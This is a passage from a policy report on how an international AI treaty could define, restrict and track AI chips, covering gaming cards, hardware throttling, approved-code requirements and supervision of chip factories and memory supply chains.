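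This gap is tolerable for export controls, which are meant to keep China behind the United States, because a developer who has to use V100s is well behind. A treaty that aims to stop all training above 10^24 FLOP would need much lower chip thresholds, because anyone with enough old chips could still break it. It would also be harder to amend. The United States took a year to correct its definition even though it didn't need China's consent, while under MIRI's agreement either country could veto a change.

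### Other ways to define an AI chip

Regulators could use other criteria instead of TPP or alongside it. Each covers some chips that pose little risk and misses some that are useful for AI. The examples below use manufacturers' specifications and launch prices, and the $10,000 price limit is only an illustration.

| Definition | A harmless chip it would cover | A useful AI chip it would miss |
|---|---|---|
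| High TPP or density, with no exception for gaming | Nvidia RTX 5080 gaming card | Nvidia V100 |
| Large HBM and matrix units | Intel Xeon CPU Max, for scientific computing | Nvidia RTX 5090 |
| Sold for data centres | Nvidia L4, for video and light AI work | Nvidia RTX 5090 |
| Price above $10,000 | AMD EPYC 9965, a server CPU | Nvidia RTX 5090 |
| At least 30 billion transistors | Apple M3 Max laptop chip | Nvidia V100 |
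| Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | laptop chips in a large office | a single Nvidia Rubin |

MIRI suggests that inspectors could recognise today's AI chips by their large amount of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and their matrix units, though it expects designs to change. These features are useful in a factory, where an inspector can see HBM beside the processor without testing the chip, but less useful as a legal definition. Such a definition could cover Intel's Xeon CPU Max, a general-purpose processor that laboratories use for work such as physics simulations, because it has 64 GB of HBM and matrix circuits in every core. It would also miss all gaming cards, which have no HBM.

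Dropping the HBM requirement would extend the law to the gaming cards and most new laptops, including those with the Snapdragon chip, whose TPP is only 640. Regulators would then need a limit on the size of matrix units, which TPP already provides. TPP counts every processing unit on a chip, so a manufacturer cannot avoid the limit by calling the chip a CPU.

Computers with large shared memory are harder to classify. In 2025 Apple launched the M3 Ultra, a desktop chip whose CPU and graphics cores share up to 512 GB of ordinary memory, more than six times the memory of an H100. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. If each parameter takes 4 bits, the model fills about 336 GB and the chip must fetch 18.5 GB per token. The M3 Ultra can read 819 GB a second from memory, so it could generate at most 44 tokens a second for one user. A desktop computer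 with no HBM can therefore run a model that was recently near the state of the art, though it is far too slow to train one.

A limit on memory capacity would not solve this, since ordinary database servers hold far more than 512 GB. A limit on memory bandwidth would work better, but one low enough to include the M3 Ultra would come close to covering standard servers. A recent server CPU with twelve memory channels can fetch about 614 GB a second.

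The US exception for gaming cards relies on the seller's stated purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security added it to keep the rule from covering more consumer chips as they became faster. But a manufacturer can sell almost the same silicon for gaming or for data centres. Nvidia's L4, a small data-centre card, and its RTX 4070 Ti, a gaming card, use the same processor design. The L4 has a TPP of about 1,940 and a density of 6.6, which puts it in the most powerful class. The gaming card is faster, with a TPP of about 2,560, but the exception applies to it.

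Buyers can also ignore the stated purpose. IAPS cites news reports that Chinese workshops were refitting gaming cards for AI by adding memory or reshaping them for data centres. It still advised the government to keep the distinction for now, because chip designers can get around precise technical definitions and it knew of no proposed definition that was robust enough. It also recommended that manufacturers distinguish gaming cards more clearly from data-centre chips, which would make the definition easier to write.

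Finished products that contain controlled chips are also hard to classify. One company complained to the government that a civilian machine might need a licence because of a single controlled chip inside it. Officials refused to exempt computers containing such chips, since exporters could then evade the rule by building chips into larger products. But they said they did not treat appliances such as DNA sequencers as computers. Treaty negotiators would have to decide how far to rely on this distinction, because someone could remove the chip from an appliance.

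Price is easy to check on an invoice but has little to do with how much AI work a chip can do. High-end gaming cards cost less than a tenth as much as data-centre GPUs, and IAPS estimated that they offer three to six times as much theoretical performance for the money. A law restricting chips above a set price would exempt some of the cheapest computing available but cover AMD's EPYC 9965, a general-purpose server CPU that launched at $14,813. Manufacturers could also get under the limit by charging less for the chip and more for software or support.

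A factory can count a chip's transistors without relying on the designer. TPP, by contrast, depends on the highest speed the manufacturer claims in its documents, and a factory making chips for another company may not know whether that claim is honest. The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore told factories to presume that certain chips made with a 16-nanometre or finer process were controlled. One way to overturn the presumption was to show that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. The factory could estimate the number by multiplying the area of the silicon by the number of transistors the process fits into each square millimetre. For chips without HBM, the limit was to rise to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

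Transistor count can help flag chips for closer review, but it would be a poor basis for a ban. Apple's M3 Max, a laptop chip, has 92 billion transistors, more than the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100 AI chip. Nvidia's V100, an older AI chip, has 21 billion. Under the US rules, a trusted designer could clear a large chip by declaring its total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. The November 2026 rule narrowed the options for designers without trusted status.

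MIRI's limit on clusters avoids much of this by regulating the total computing power in one place, whatever chips supply it. It still relies on TPP to add up different chips, and the limit of 16 H100s comes to about 253,000. Read literally, the draft would count 400 Snapdragon laptops in one office building as a cluster above the limit. A single Rubin is well under the limit, but if it sustained half its peak speed, it would take about 13 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, the point at which MIRI wants supervision to begin.

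Negotiators could exempt the laptops by not counting chips below a certain TPP. A threshold of 1,600, for example, would exclude the Snapdragon but still include the RTX 5090 and the V100. But owners could then combine any number of chips rated just below 1,600, so the treaty would need a separate limit on how many exempt chips may work together on one task.

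## Could consumer chips be redesigned so that they cannot run AI?

Manufacturers could make gaming cards much slower at AI, but any chip that runs whatever code its owner writes can run a neural network. To exclude AI completely, a card would have to run only approved programs, as a games console does. Slower cards would still help a treaty that exempts consumer chips, because a hidden cluster of them would be less useful for AI.

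### How much do gaming cards matter?

Gaming cards are poorly suited to training frontier models, but people already use them to train small models and to run fairly good ones. IAPS simulated Chinese buyers stockpiling high-end cards until 2035. A well-funded effort could collect hundreds of thousands or millions within ten years, though better export policy and enforcement could cut the total to about a third. The stockpile could quickly repeat the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, but would not keep pace with frontier models.

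IAPS expected such a stockpile of gaming cards to supply at most about a fifth as much computing power as China's own AI chips, so it saw little reason for China to build one if those chips became plentiful. A worldwide limit on AI chips would remove that alternative and make gaming cards more attractive than IAPS assumed.

There is newer evidence that clusters of gaming cards work. Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Puro-2B*, trained a language model with 2 billion parameters entirely on RTX 5090s. The team, mostly at Tsinghua University in Beijing, could not get Nvidia's newest data-centre chips because of cost and policy constraints. They used 24 cards for ten days and 96 cards for another week, and their model came close to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model that the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2024. The speeds they measured imply a total of about 1.65×10^22 FLOP:

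```
24 cards × 238 trillion FLOP/s × 10.43 days  =  0.51×10^22 FLOP
96 cards × 192 trillion FLOP/s ×  7.16 days  =  1.14×10^22 FLOP
```

MIRI's draft agreement would require supervision for a run of this size, and it would require the owner to declare the 96 cards, which equal about 41 H100s at 8 bits. But the owner would not have to declare 24 cards, which equal only about ten H100s and could have done the whole run in 34 days.

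The run was still tiny by frontier standards, since Grok 4 took about 30,000 times as much computing. Each card also worked about a fifth more slowly in the larger cluster, partly because the cards spent more time exchanging results. The team put the cost of the final run alone at less than $6,900. They calculated that an RTX 5090 does about 2.7 times as much computing per dollar as an H200. That probably overstates the gaming card's advantage, because they compared the cost of owning it for five years with the price of renting the H200.

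Running a finished model is much easier. Epoch AI found that open models small enough to run on one top gaming card matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. EXAONE 4.0 32B, for example, scored 74% on a test of graduate-level science questions in July 2025, close to the 75% that OpenAI's o1 had scored the previous December. The comparison ends in August 2025, and Epoch AI warns that the real gap may be longer because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests.

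Researchers disagree about what to do with these cards. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) includes limits on their sale, and possibly compulsory monitoring, among the measures for a halt. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, would probably exempt them if governments stop anyone from stockpiling them for clusters. They argue that inspectors or intelligence agencies would notice if large companies or states used many gaming cards, and that small users would be unlikely to obtain a powerful model. The second argument depends on developers keeping such models private, but anyone can download the models in Epoch AI's comparison. Koopmanschap and Barten left consumer GPUs out of their survey of enforcement methods and called for further research on whether these chips could be used to break an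 agreement.

### Graphics and AI use the same arithmetic

Games build scenes out of small triangles. To turn an object, a graphics card takes each triangle's corners, stored as short lists of numbers, and multiplies each list by a grid of 16 numbers. This is a small matrix multiplication. Early graphics cards had fixed circuits for such steps and could do little else. In 2001 Nvidia made its cards programmable so that studios could write their own lighting effects, and in 2007 it released CUDA, software that lets the cards run general programs.

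AI researchers soon took advantage of this. In 2012 a team at the University of Toronto took less than a week to train AlexNet, the image-recognition network that helped start the current AI boom, on two gaming cards that had no matrix units.

Games now use neural networks to draw their images. Since 2018 Nvidia's DLSS software has used one to enlarge low-resolution pictures, and the version released with the RTX 50 cards in 2025 can generate three of every four frames a player sees. HotHardware's *NVIDIA RTX Blackwell In-Depth* reports that Nvidia and Microsoft have also given game developers direct access to the matrix units through DirectX, the software most Windows games use to control the graphics card. NVIDIA (2025) promotes small networks called neural shaders, which can help with lighting, materials and other parts of a scene.

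Games and chatbots now both use neural networks, and those networks differ mostly in size. The ones in games have to finish within a few thousandths of a second, so they are far smaller than language models. The table lists six ways to change a graphics card.

| Change | Effect on training | Effect on running models | What owners would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove matrix units | several times slower | slow to read long texts, little change in writing speed | AI-generated frames and fast image analysis |
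| Cut low-precision speed | about a quarter to a third slower | many users at once slower, one user little affected | some speed in image generation and neural graphics |
| Limit memory | large models very slow | large models very slow, small ones unaffected | detailed games and medical imaging |
| Block links between cards | large clusters slower | no effect if the model fits on one card | multi-card rendering and simulation |
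| Detect AI in firmware | slower if detection works | slower if detection works | speed whenever the card mistakes other work for AI |
| Run only signed programs | blocked unless approved | blocked unless approved | the freedom to write and run their own software |

### Slower arithmetic

Without matrix units, an RTX 5090 would be between 2 and 16 times slower at AI arithmetic, depending on the precision. HMC Tech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Full Specs* lists peak speeds that allow the comparison (in trillions of operations per second, with running totals kept at 32 bits for the 16-bit and 8-bit rows):

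```
ordinary graphics circuits     105
matrix units at 16 bits        210    2 times as fast
matrix units at  8 bits        419    4 times as fast
matrix units at  4 bits      1,680   16 times as fast
```

The Puro-2B run gives a more realistic estimate because it mixed precisions. About 72% of its matrix arithmetic used 8 bits and the rest used 16. Luo and colleagues calculate a combined peak of 327 trillion operations a second for this mix. The peak speed of ordinary circuits would be about 3.1 times lower. If they sustained the same share of that peak, the 17.6-day run would take 55 days.

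That would be a nuisance for a small developer, and the gap would narrow as ordinary circuits improved. The RTX 5090's ordinary circuits are 27% faster than the RTX 4090's, which were more than twice as fast as the RTX 3090's, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Blackwell architecture deep dive*. The same gains over the next two generations would almost make up the loss. The RTX 5090's ordinary circuits already do about 84% as many 16-bit operations per second as the matrix units of the V100, the chip OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

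Removing matrix units would have even less effect on someone using a chatbot at home. A model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion operations per token, so ordinary circuits could in theory produce 6,500 tokens a second, but the speed of the card's memory already limits it to 224. Reading a 10,000-token document would slow down more, from about 0.4 seconds to at least 1.5, because the card can process all those tokens together, which makes arithmetic speed more important.

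Players would lose most of the benefit of DLSS, or wait longer for each frame. Manufacturers could instead build a neural network for enlarging pictures permanently into the chip, but then they could not improve it after selling the card. Scientists who simulate molecules or fluids would lose little, because much of that work uses ordinary circuits. Hospitals and laboratories that run neural networks on gaming cards to analyse scans or microscope images would need more time or more cards.

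A milder change would keep the matrix units but remove their fastest low-precision modes. Luo and colleagues found that 8-bit arithmetic made training 1.36 times faster than 16-bit arithmetic for a model of about 2 billion parameters. *LLMQ* (2025), which describes software for training on gaming cards, gives a gain of about 50% for sufficiently large models. Removing the 8-bit mode would thus cut training speed by roughly a quarter to a third. It would barely affect a single conversation with a chatbot, since software can store parameters in a short format and convert them to a longer one for the arithmetic. The effect on image generation would be larger. NVIDIA measured more than twice the speed, with half the memory, when it ran a popular image generator at 4 bits on an RTX 5090.

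Removing the higher-precision modes might hinder training more, since training usually needs greater numerical precision than inference. But Nvidia reported in 2025 that it had trained a 12-billion-parameter model mostly at 4 bits, and any gaming card needs 32-bit circuits for graphics.

Nvidia already limits how fast its gaming cards run AI. The cards run at half speed when calculations use 32-bit running totals, which Luo and colleagues describe as an artificial limit, though they still found the cards good value.

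Nvidia has made further cuts for China to keep its top gaming cards below the US limit of 4,800 TPP. The RTX 4090D, launched in December 2023, has 11% fewer graphics cores than the RTX 4090, and Nvidia said it was about 5% slower in games. The RTX 5090D, launched in January 2025, keeps all the graphics cores and memory of the RTX 5090, but Nvidia rates its AI speed at 2,375 trillion operations a second instead of 3,352, a 29% cut that brings its TPP down to 4,750.

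The RTX 5090D is evidence that a manufacturer can slow AI without removing any graphics cores. However, Nvidia cut only enough to get under a legal limit, and the card still has about 30% of an H100's 8-bit speed. Its memory can supply data to a chatbot as quickly as an ordinary RTX 5090's. A later version for China, released in August 2025, has 24 GB of memory instead of 32 and fetches data 25% more slowly, which would lower the maximum speed of an 8 GB language model from 224 tokens a second to 168.

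### Less memory

A limit on a graphics card's memory would hinder training and inference only for models that do not fit in that memory. The computer's main memory can hold what the card cannot, though moving data back and forth takes time. *MegaTrain* (2026) describes software that trained a 14-billion-parameter model on one RTX 3090, a gaming card from 2020 with 24 GB of memory, even though the parameters alone take up 28 GB at 16 bits.

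The software reached about 30 trillion operations a second. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the software could process about 360 tokens a second. At that speed, adapting an existing model using 10 million tokens of new text would take about eight hours. Training the same model from scratch on 280 billion tokens, a typical amount for a model of its size, would take 25 years. A memory limit would therefore do little to stop an owner from modifying a downloaded model, though MIRI's agreement restricts such modification separately.

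Smaller models would still run under the limit. Epoch AI's data include an 8-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek that scored 61% on the graduate-level science test in May 2025, about the same as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored the previous October. Its parameters take up about 4 GB when stored at 4 bits each. An 8 GB cap would rule out the best models that people now run on gaming cards, but they could still run this one.

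That cap would also hurt games, since many recent ones need more than 8 GB for their most detailed settings. It would hurt medicine too. nnU-Net is widely used software for outlining organs and tumours on scans, and its developers recommend at least 10 GB for training and name several gaming cards as suitable. Memory limits have also sometimes been bypassed after sale. Within about a year of the RTX 4090D's launch, workshops in China were offering the card with 48 GB, twice the original amount.

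### Blocking links between cards

Weakening the links between cards targets large-scale training more closely than any other change that leaves a card able to run any program. A gaming card used on its own does not need to exchange results with another card. Nvidia has left NVLink, its dedicated link, out of its gaming cards since 2022 and also disables direct transfers between them over the general-purpose PCI Express connection.

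Luo and colleagues defeated the second restriction within 19 months of the RTX 5090's launch. In their tests, 24 cards in three servers could pool results at about 8.9 GB a second with the restriction and 19.9 GB a second without it.

For a small model, the restriction slows training much less than it slows communication between cards. At 16 bits each, the adjustments to 2 billion parameters take up 4 GB, and pooling them requires sending roughly 8 GB in and out of each card. This takes about 0.9 seconds with the restriction and 0.4 without. Each training step on 24 cards took about 13 seconds, so the restriction would have added about 4%. On 96 cards, a step took only four seconds because each card had less to do, so the same half-second would have added about 12%. The penalty grows with the size of the cluster and the model, which suits a treaty meant to prevent large training runs.

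Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest a much tighter version for data centres. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to one another but only a very slow connection to anything outside. That connection could carry text, which takes a few bytes per token, but not the gigabytes of adjustments that training produces. Inspectors would need physical access to check that nobody had added a faster connection.

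Slowing the connection between chips is harder with a gaming card, because games load their scenery over the same connection that training would use. Manufacturers might slow only the data leaving the card, since a desktop card sends its pictures straight to the monitor. But many laptops send finished frames through the rest of the computer, which takes about 2 GB a second for 4K video at 60 frames a second. Film studios and scientists who use several cards on one job would also lose speed. Inference on a single card would continue as before.

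### Detecting AI in firmware

A card's firmware, the built-in software that controls it, could check for AI and slow the card when it detects any. Games would run normally if the firmware could distinguish them from AI. Scher and Thiergart think it is probably difficult to classify a chip's work from outside signs, such as its power use, when a well-resourced state is trying to hide it. Firmware has access to more information than an outside observer, but it would still have to distinguish a forbidden neural network from the ones in games.

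Slowing the card is the easier part of the problem. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) simulated an A100 data-centre chip with adjustable limits on its internal memory, mainly the cache that holds recently used data close to the processor. Cutting the cache to an eighth of its size slowed an AI model's reading of text by about 80%. Making the cache respond eight times more slowly slowed the writing of text by a similar amount. Six other programs, for graphics, format conversion and scientific computing, mostly lost far less speed, though one of the limits considerably slowed a physics simulation. Disabling processor cores instead slowed nearly every program.

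This suggests that a chip can slow language models without slowing everything else to the same degree. The study did not test games, training or a consumer card, and it left detection to other researchers. The slowdown may also be too small. If the RTX 5090's limit of 224 tokens a second fell by 80%, the card could still generate about 45 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read. An owner could also use more cards to serve more people.

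### The limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia tried a limit of this kind on millions of gaming cards in 2021. Miners were buying them to earn Ethereum, a cryptocurrency then paid out for running repetitive calculations, and players could not find the cards in shops. The RTX 3060, launched that February, had a limiter that detected Ethereum mining and halved its speed. Nvidia also offered miners a separate line of cards.

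Nvidia's limit on Ethereum mining failed on the first card after about three weeks. In May 2021 Nvidia began selling new versions of several cards with a stronger limit, called Lite Hash Rate. By August miners could run the limited cards at about 70% of their normal mining speed, and by May 2022 they could mine at full speed on nearly all of them. Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, and Nvidia removed the limit from its software the following month.

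AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in gaming cards, refused to impose similar limits. "We will not be blocking any workload, not just mining for that matter," a product manager said in March 2021, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Confirms it Won't Block any Workloads on its Graphics Cards* (2021). A rule for AI would therefore have to apply to every manufacturer, or buyers would switch to one whose chips had no limits.

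AMD's cards were slow at mining anyway, because AMD had designed them with a large cache and a slower connection to main graphics memory. The cache helps games, which often reuse the same data, but mining depends on the connection to main memory. TechPowerUp reported that AMD's top card, the RX 6900 XT, mined at about 54 million attempts a second, no faster than a much smaller AMD card from the previous generation. Nvidia's RTX 3090 mined at up to 120 million.

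A similar design would slow language models, which also depend on memory bandwidth. The RX 6900 XT reads 512 GB a second from memory, so it could generate at most 64 tokens a second with the 8 GB model, which is still fast enough for one person using a chatbot. Unlike Nvidia's limiter, this limit is built into the circuits, so new software cannot remove it.

The mining limit shows that a company can ship ordinary gaming cards with a selective limit that doesn't spoil games. It also shows that owners will work hard to defeat such a limit when doing so is profitable. Miners completely defeated the strengthened version after about a year, though it reduced their income in the meantime.

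AI would be harder to detect than Ethereum mining, which was one fixed calculation with a public description, because AI programs vary widely and change every month. Halving a miner's speed could also eliminate the profit, whereas someone training a forbidden model might wait twice as long. But defeating Nvidia's limit carried little legal risk, and Nvidia could drop the limit at any time. A treaty could punish people who defeat an AI limit and require manufacturers to keep repairing it.

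### Licence terms

In late 2017, Nvidia changed its gaming-card licence to ban data-centre use, except for cryptocurrency work. In *Here’s where Nvidia doesn’t want you to run its GeForce GPUs*, TechRadar asked how Nvidia would enforce the rule and whether a university's cluster counted as a data centre.

The licence seems to have had some effect. Luo and colleagues say it is why RTX 5090s are not widely available to rent. But an investment company supplied computing for their project, and some private providers confirmed they rented out similar hardware. A licence can discourage large companies with reputations to protect, but it does not change the card itself and would not stop a state or a secret project.

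### Running only approved programs

Games consoles show what a complete restriction would look like. A PlayStation or Xbox contains a powerful graphics chip but normally runs only programs that carry the manufacturer's digital signature, a code that the console can check but that nobody can produce without the manufacturer's secret key. A gaming card with the same rule could block both training and inference.

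This protection has had mixed results. Sony at first let PlayStation 3 owners install other operating systems, and the US Air Force built a supercomputer from about 1,700 of the consoles. Sony withdrew the feature in 2010, and hackers defeated the console's protection by the end of that year, four years after its launch. No one published a major break of Microsoft's Xbox One until more than ten years after its 2013 launch. Hackers may have had less reason to attack it because Microsoft let owners run homemade programs in a separate mode.

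Aarne and Petrie mention console-style restrictions as a cheap way to make most new consumer chips harder to misuse. Governments could encourage manufacturers to adopt them by placing a small tax on graphics cards that can run any program or have fast networking. Most gamers might hardly notice the restrictions, but some people would still need general-purpose cards, and a small tax would not stop anyone determined to buy them.

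A compulsory version would be much more disruptive. PC owners use their cards for homemade games, student projects, video editing and scientific software that a small team may change every day. Folding@home, a project that studies proteins on volunteers' computers, would need approval for each new version of its programs. Whoever held the key could also block software for commercial or political reasons. A signature only identifies who approved a program, so approvers would have to work out whether a game-making tool or web browser could also run a large neural network.

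Some computer scientists want the card to check the program's behaviour. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, points out that computers now run almost any software that isn't known to be harmful. He would instead have hardware run only software that comes with a proof that it is safe. Developers would have to show, for example, that an AI system will not copy itself or break into other computers.

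Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro make a similar case in *Provably safe systems* (2023). Their approach builds on proof-carrying code, a 1990s idea in which a program comes with a mathematical proof that it obeys a certain rule. The hardware runs the program only after checking that every step of the proof is valid. Proofs can be very hard to find but are fairly easy to check, so a small, simple checker could control a very complicated program. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to find the proofs and to turn parts of neural networks into ordinary code that is easier to reason about. The hardware would also have to detect tampering and erase its secret keys if someone opened it.

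Proofs of this kind exist for some important but small programs. A team in Australia proved that seL4, an operating system core of about 9,000 lines of code, meets its specification, which took around 20 person-years. AI may make such proofs much less work. Stating what has to be proved is harder. A rule such as "this program never writes outside its own memory" has an exact meaning, but nobody has an exact definition of a safe answer from a chatbot, and the harm often depends on what a person does with the answer.

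These proposals are aimed at dangerous AI in general, and it would be awkward to apply them to gaming cards first. Almost no existing game comes with a proof, so a card that required one would be useless to players at launch. A narrower rule might limit how much matrix arithmetic a program can do without special permission. This would avoid the need to define safety, but would again require distinguishing a long gaming session from a small training run.

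### The cards people already own

None of these changes would affect cards people have already bought. Jon Peddie Research counted about 35 million desktop graphics cards shipped in 2024 alone. A hundred million cards as fast as the RTX 4060, a popular mid-range model, would match the 8-bit computing power of about 6 million H100s, or at most about two-fifths of the world's stock of AI chips in January 2026.

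Slow connections between homes would make it very hard to use many of these cards together for one large training run. But anyone can buy used cards and put them in the same room. Thirty-seven RTX 5090s would stay under MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents. At the speed per card Luo and colleagues reached with 24 cards, they could perform 10^22 FLOP in about 13 days, but would need more than three and a half years to reach 10^24.

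Old gaming cards also stay in use for a long time. Nvidia's GTX 1060, launched in 2016, was still the most common card among users of the game shop Steam for most of 2022. If manufacturers announced a restricted design in advance, buyers could stock up on unrestricted cards first. IAPS cites reports that Chinese resellers were already stockpiling gaming cards for AI.

Aarne and Petrie consider a recall impractical and conclude that limits on new cards would do too little against malicious users to justify the cost. That is reasonable for the first few years, but restrictions would matter more later if old cards became too slow to be useful, which also depends on how much computing a dangerous model needs by then. While old cards remained useful, a treaty would have to rely on finding large collections of them, since a household could legally own one or two.

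## Could chip production be supervised and existing AI chips found?

Inspectors could probably supervise the production of new data-centre chips, because nearly all of them pass through a few factories. Finding the chips already in use would be harder. Large data centres are easy to spot, but researchers know of no reliable way to find a few hundred chips in an ordinary building. MIRI's draft agreement would require states to find any group larger than 16 H100s.

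### From wafer to server

An H100 begins as part of a wafer, a polished disc of silicon 300 millimetres across. At TSMC, which dominates this step, lithography machines use light to print circuits onto the wafer one layer at a time. The finest layers need ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. TSMC produces most AI chips on versions of its 5-nanometre process, and probably only two or three plants can run it, according to MIRI's notes on If Anyone Builds It. One wafer fits about 63 processors of the H100's size, though some will be faulty.

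The high-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes from other companies. SK Hynix sold more than half of it in 2025, and Samsung and Micron sold nearly all the rest. Each H100 needs five stacks. TSMC mounts the processor and the memory side by side on a layer of silicon that connects them, which it calls chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS) packaging. TSMC essentially controls the world's capacity for this step too, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*. After the chips are tested, companies such as Dell, Supermicro and Lenovo build them into servers, usually with eight H100s in each.

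Nvidia's American rivals depend on the same suppliers. Epoch AI explains that Google develops its chips with Broadcom and that Amazon gets help from Marvell and Alchip. TSMC makes the processors for both Google and Amazon. An inspector in TSMC's packaging plants would see most of the world's AI chips, whoever designed them.

### Where inspectors would count

Wafer factories are a poor place to count AI chips because most of their output goes into other products. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used only about 12% of the world's advanced processor output in 2025. Apple and Qualcomm take much of the rest for phones and laptops, and TSMC's 5-nanometre lines have also made AMD's desktop processors and Nvidia's gaming cards. But the same four designers used over 90% of the capacity for CoWoS, TSMC's advanced packaging process, and of the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM),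 so an inspector at the packaging or memory stage would mostly see parts for AI chips.

MIRI's notes recommend monitoring the processors, the HBM and every later step, including packaging, testing and server assembly. Counting at several steps lets inspectors compare the results:

```
1,000 H100s need   1,000 processors (about 16 wafers, before defects)
                   5,000 HBM stacks
                     125 eight-chip servers
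```

If memory makers delivered 5,000 stacks but the packaging plant used only 4,500, enough for 900 chips, inspectors would look for the other 500. They would also need to follow the finished chips to a registered data centre. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* warns that weeks or months can pass between a chip's delivery and its installation, which gives smugglers time to divert it.

Epoch AI already does a rough version of this accounting from public information. It estimates the total supply of each component and subtracts what the four designers needed. In the last quarter of 2024, about 38% of the HBM was left over, which fits reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling it before new US export controls. But the leftover also reflects memory for smaller chip designers, unused capacity and errors in the estimates. This method might reveal a large stockpile, but not a thousand missing chips.

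Inspectors with access to factory records could be much more precise, and they would need to be, because a large factory processes tens of thousands of wafers a month and a single wafer holds enough processors for nearly four clusters of 16 H100s. Faulty processors make the count harder, because a dishonest manufacturer could report good ones as scrap. Inspectors would have to test the rejects or watch the factory destroy them.

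Inspectors could not rely on checking memory and packaging alone, either. Nvidia's L4, a small data-centre card, uses ordinary graphics memory and does not need CoWoS packaging. A state that wanted to avoid inspection could design a larger chip in the same way and accept slower memory. Inspectors would therefore also need to know what the wafer factories were making, even though AI chips are a small part of their output.

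Chipmakers do not always know who they are supplying. In 2025 the think tank CSIS, citing government officials, reported that Huawei had used other companies to obtain more than two million TSMC-made processors for its Ascend AI chips, despite US restrictions. A system that tracked every processor to its final server might have exposed this earlier, because the processors would never have reached a registered owner.

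### Stopping production

Koopmanschap and Barten propose that inspectors track each new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. They would also apply MIRI's rules on sales to non-parties and on factories that inspectors cannot monitor, with a worldwide halt as the last resort. They expect these controls to be sufficient because there are so few suppliers, but nobody has tried them. Scher and Thiergart estimate that fewer than 20 fabrication plants are needed for AI chips.

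The fastest way to halt production would be to stop packaging. An advanced wafer takes three months or more to make, so a halt that began with lithography would leave many half-finished chips. At the end of September 2025, Nvidia had Blackwell chips, the generation before Rubin, whose processors were complete but had no memory attached. States would have to register or destroy such unfinished chips, along with any spare HBM, or someone could finish them later.

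Stopping production of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and the packaging used for AI chips would leave phones and laptops largely unaffected, though it would also disrupt the supply of some networking and scientific chips. Closing TSMC's most advanced wafer lines would do far more damage to the rest of the electronics industry.

The memory makers would lose a lot of business. Memory's share of the component cost of AI chips rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, according to Epoch AI. The four large designers spent about $53 billion on components in 2025, so memory accounted for roughly $30 billion. A halt would need the consent of South Korea, where two of the three memory makers are based, as well as the United States, the Netherlands and Taiwan. China does not recognise Taiwan as a state, so even the legal basis for Chinese inspectors to enter TSMC's plants would have to be negotiated.

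### China's own factories

Supervising TSMC and its suppliers would not cover the chips China makes for itself. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party concludes that China still cannot make frontier AI chips at the scale, yield or sophistication it wants, mainly because of weak chipmaking equipment. The committee wants the United States to further exploit this weakness, so it has some reason to emphasise it.

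SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, produces processors for Huawei. It cannot buy EUV machines, so it prints the finest layers in several passes on older machines. Each extra pass costs money and raises the chance of defects. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026, roughly double the previous year's output. Each 910C has about four-fifths of the H100's speed at 16 bits.

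Memory has been another bottleneck, because Huawei had relied on foreign HBM. The same month, Huawei announced that its next generation of chips, due in 2026, would use HBM of its own design. CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary computer memory, was also developing HBM. These were still plans, and mass production can come long after a company has a working design.

China looks weak in a race to build the largest data centres, but its position would be much stronger under a treaty with a low training limit. If Huawei met its chip production target and 1% of those chips disappeared, the missing chips would be equivalent to about 4,800 H100s. Running at half their peak speed, they could reach MIRI's training limit of 10^24 FLOP in about two and a half days. Such a treaty would therefore need inspectors at SMIC as well as at TSMC.

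A state might instead build a secret factory. Koopmanschap and Barten think no covert factory could make frontier AI chips today, because the plant would be too large and complicated, and expect this to stay true for some years. They add that simpler factories could become a problem if less computing power were enough to break an agreement. Even then, they argue, the factory would be easier to find than the data centre that used its chips.

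China has already kept some work on chipmaking equipment quiet. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine in a secure laboratory in Shenzhen. The machine, completed by early 2025, could generate EUV light but had not yet made working chips, and people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for that. Hiding one prototype is far easier than hiding a factory, which needs many such machines, a constant supply of pure chemicals and a large trained workforce.

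Older chips do not need EUV. TSMC did not use it to make Nvidia's A100s or the V100s that OpenAI used for GPT-3. Many more factories can make such chips than can make H100s. A cheating state would probably find it simpler to run a secret batch through one of its known factories than to build a new one, so inspectors would also need to watch many older plants.

### Who owns the existing chips?

Koopmanschap and Barten, who published their paper in July 2026, work for the Existential Risk Observatory. Like MIRI, it campaigns for international restrictions on AI. Both groups want such restrictions to be workable, so the difficulties they concede deserve more weight than their reassurances.

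Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten report that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips can be traced to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million belong to Chinese owners and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown buyers. The paper calls these units chips, but they appear to be H100-equivalents, because Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Google's share at about 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly a quarter of the world total.

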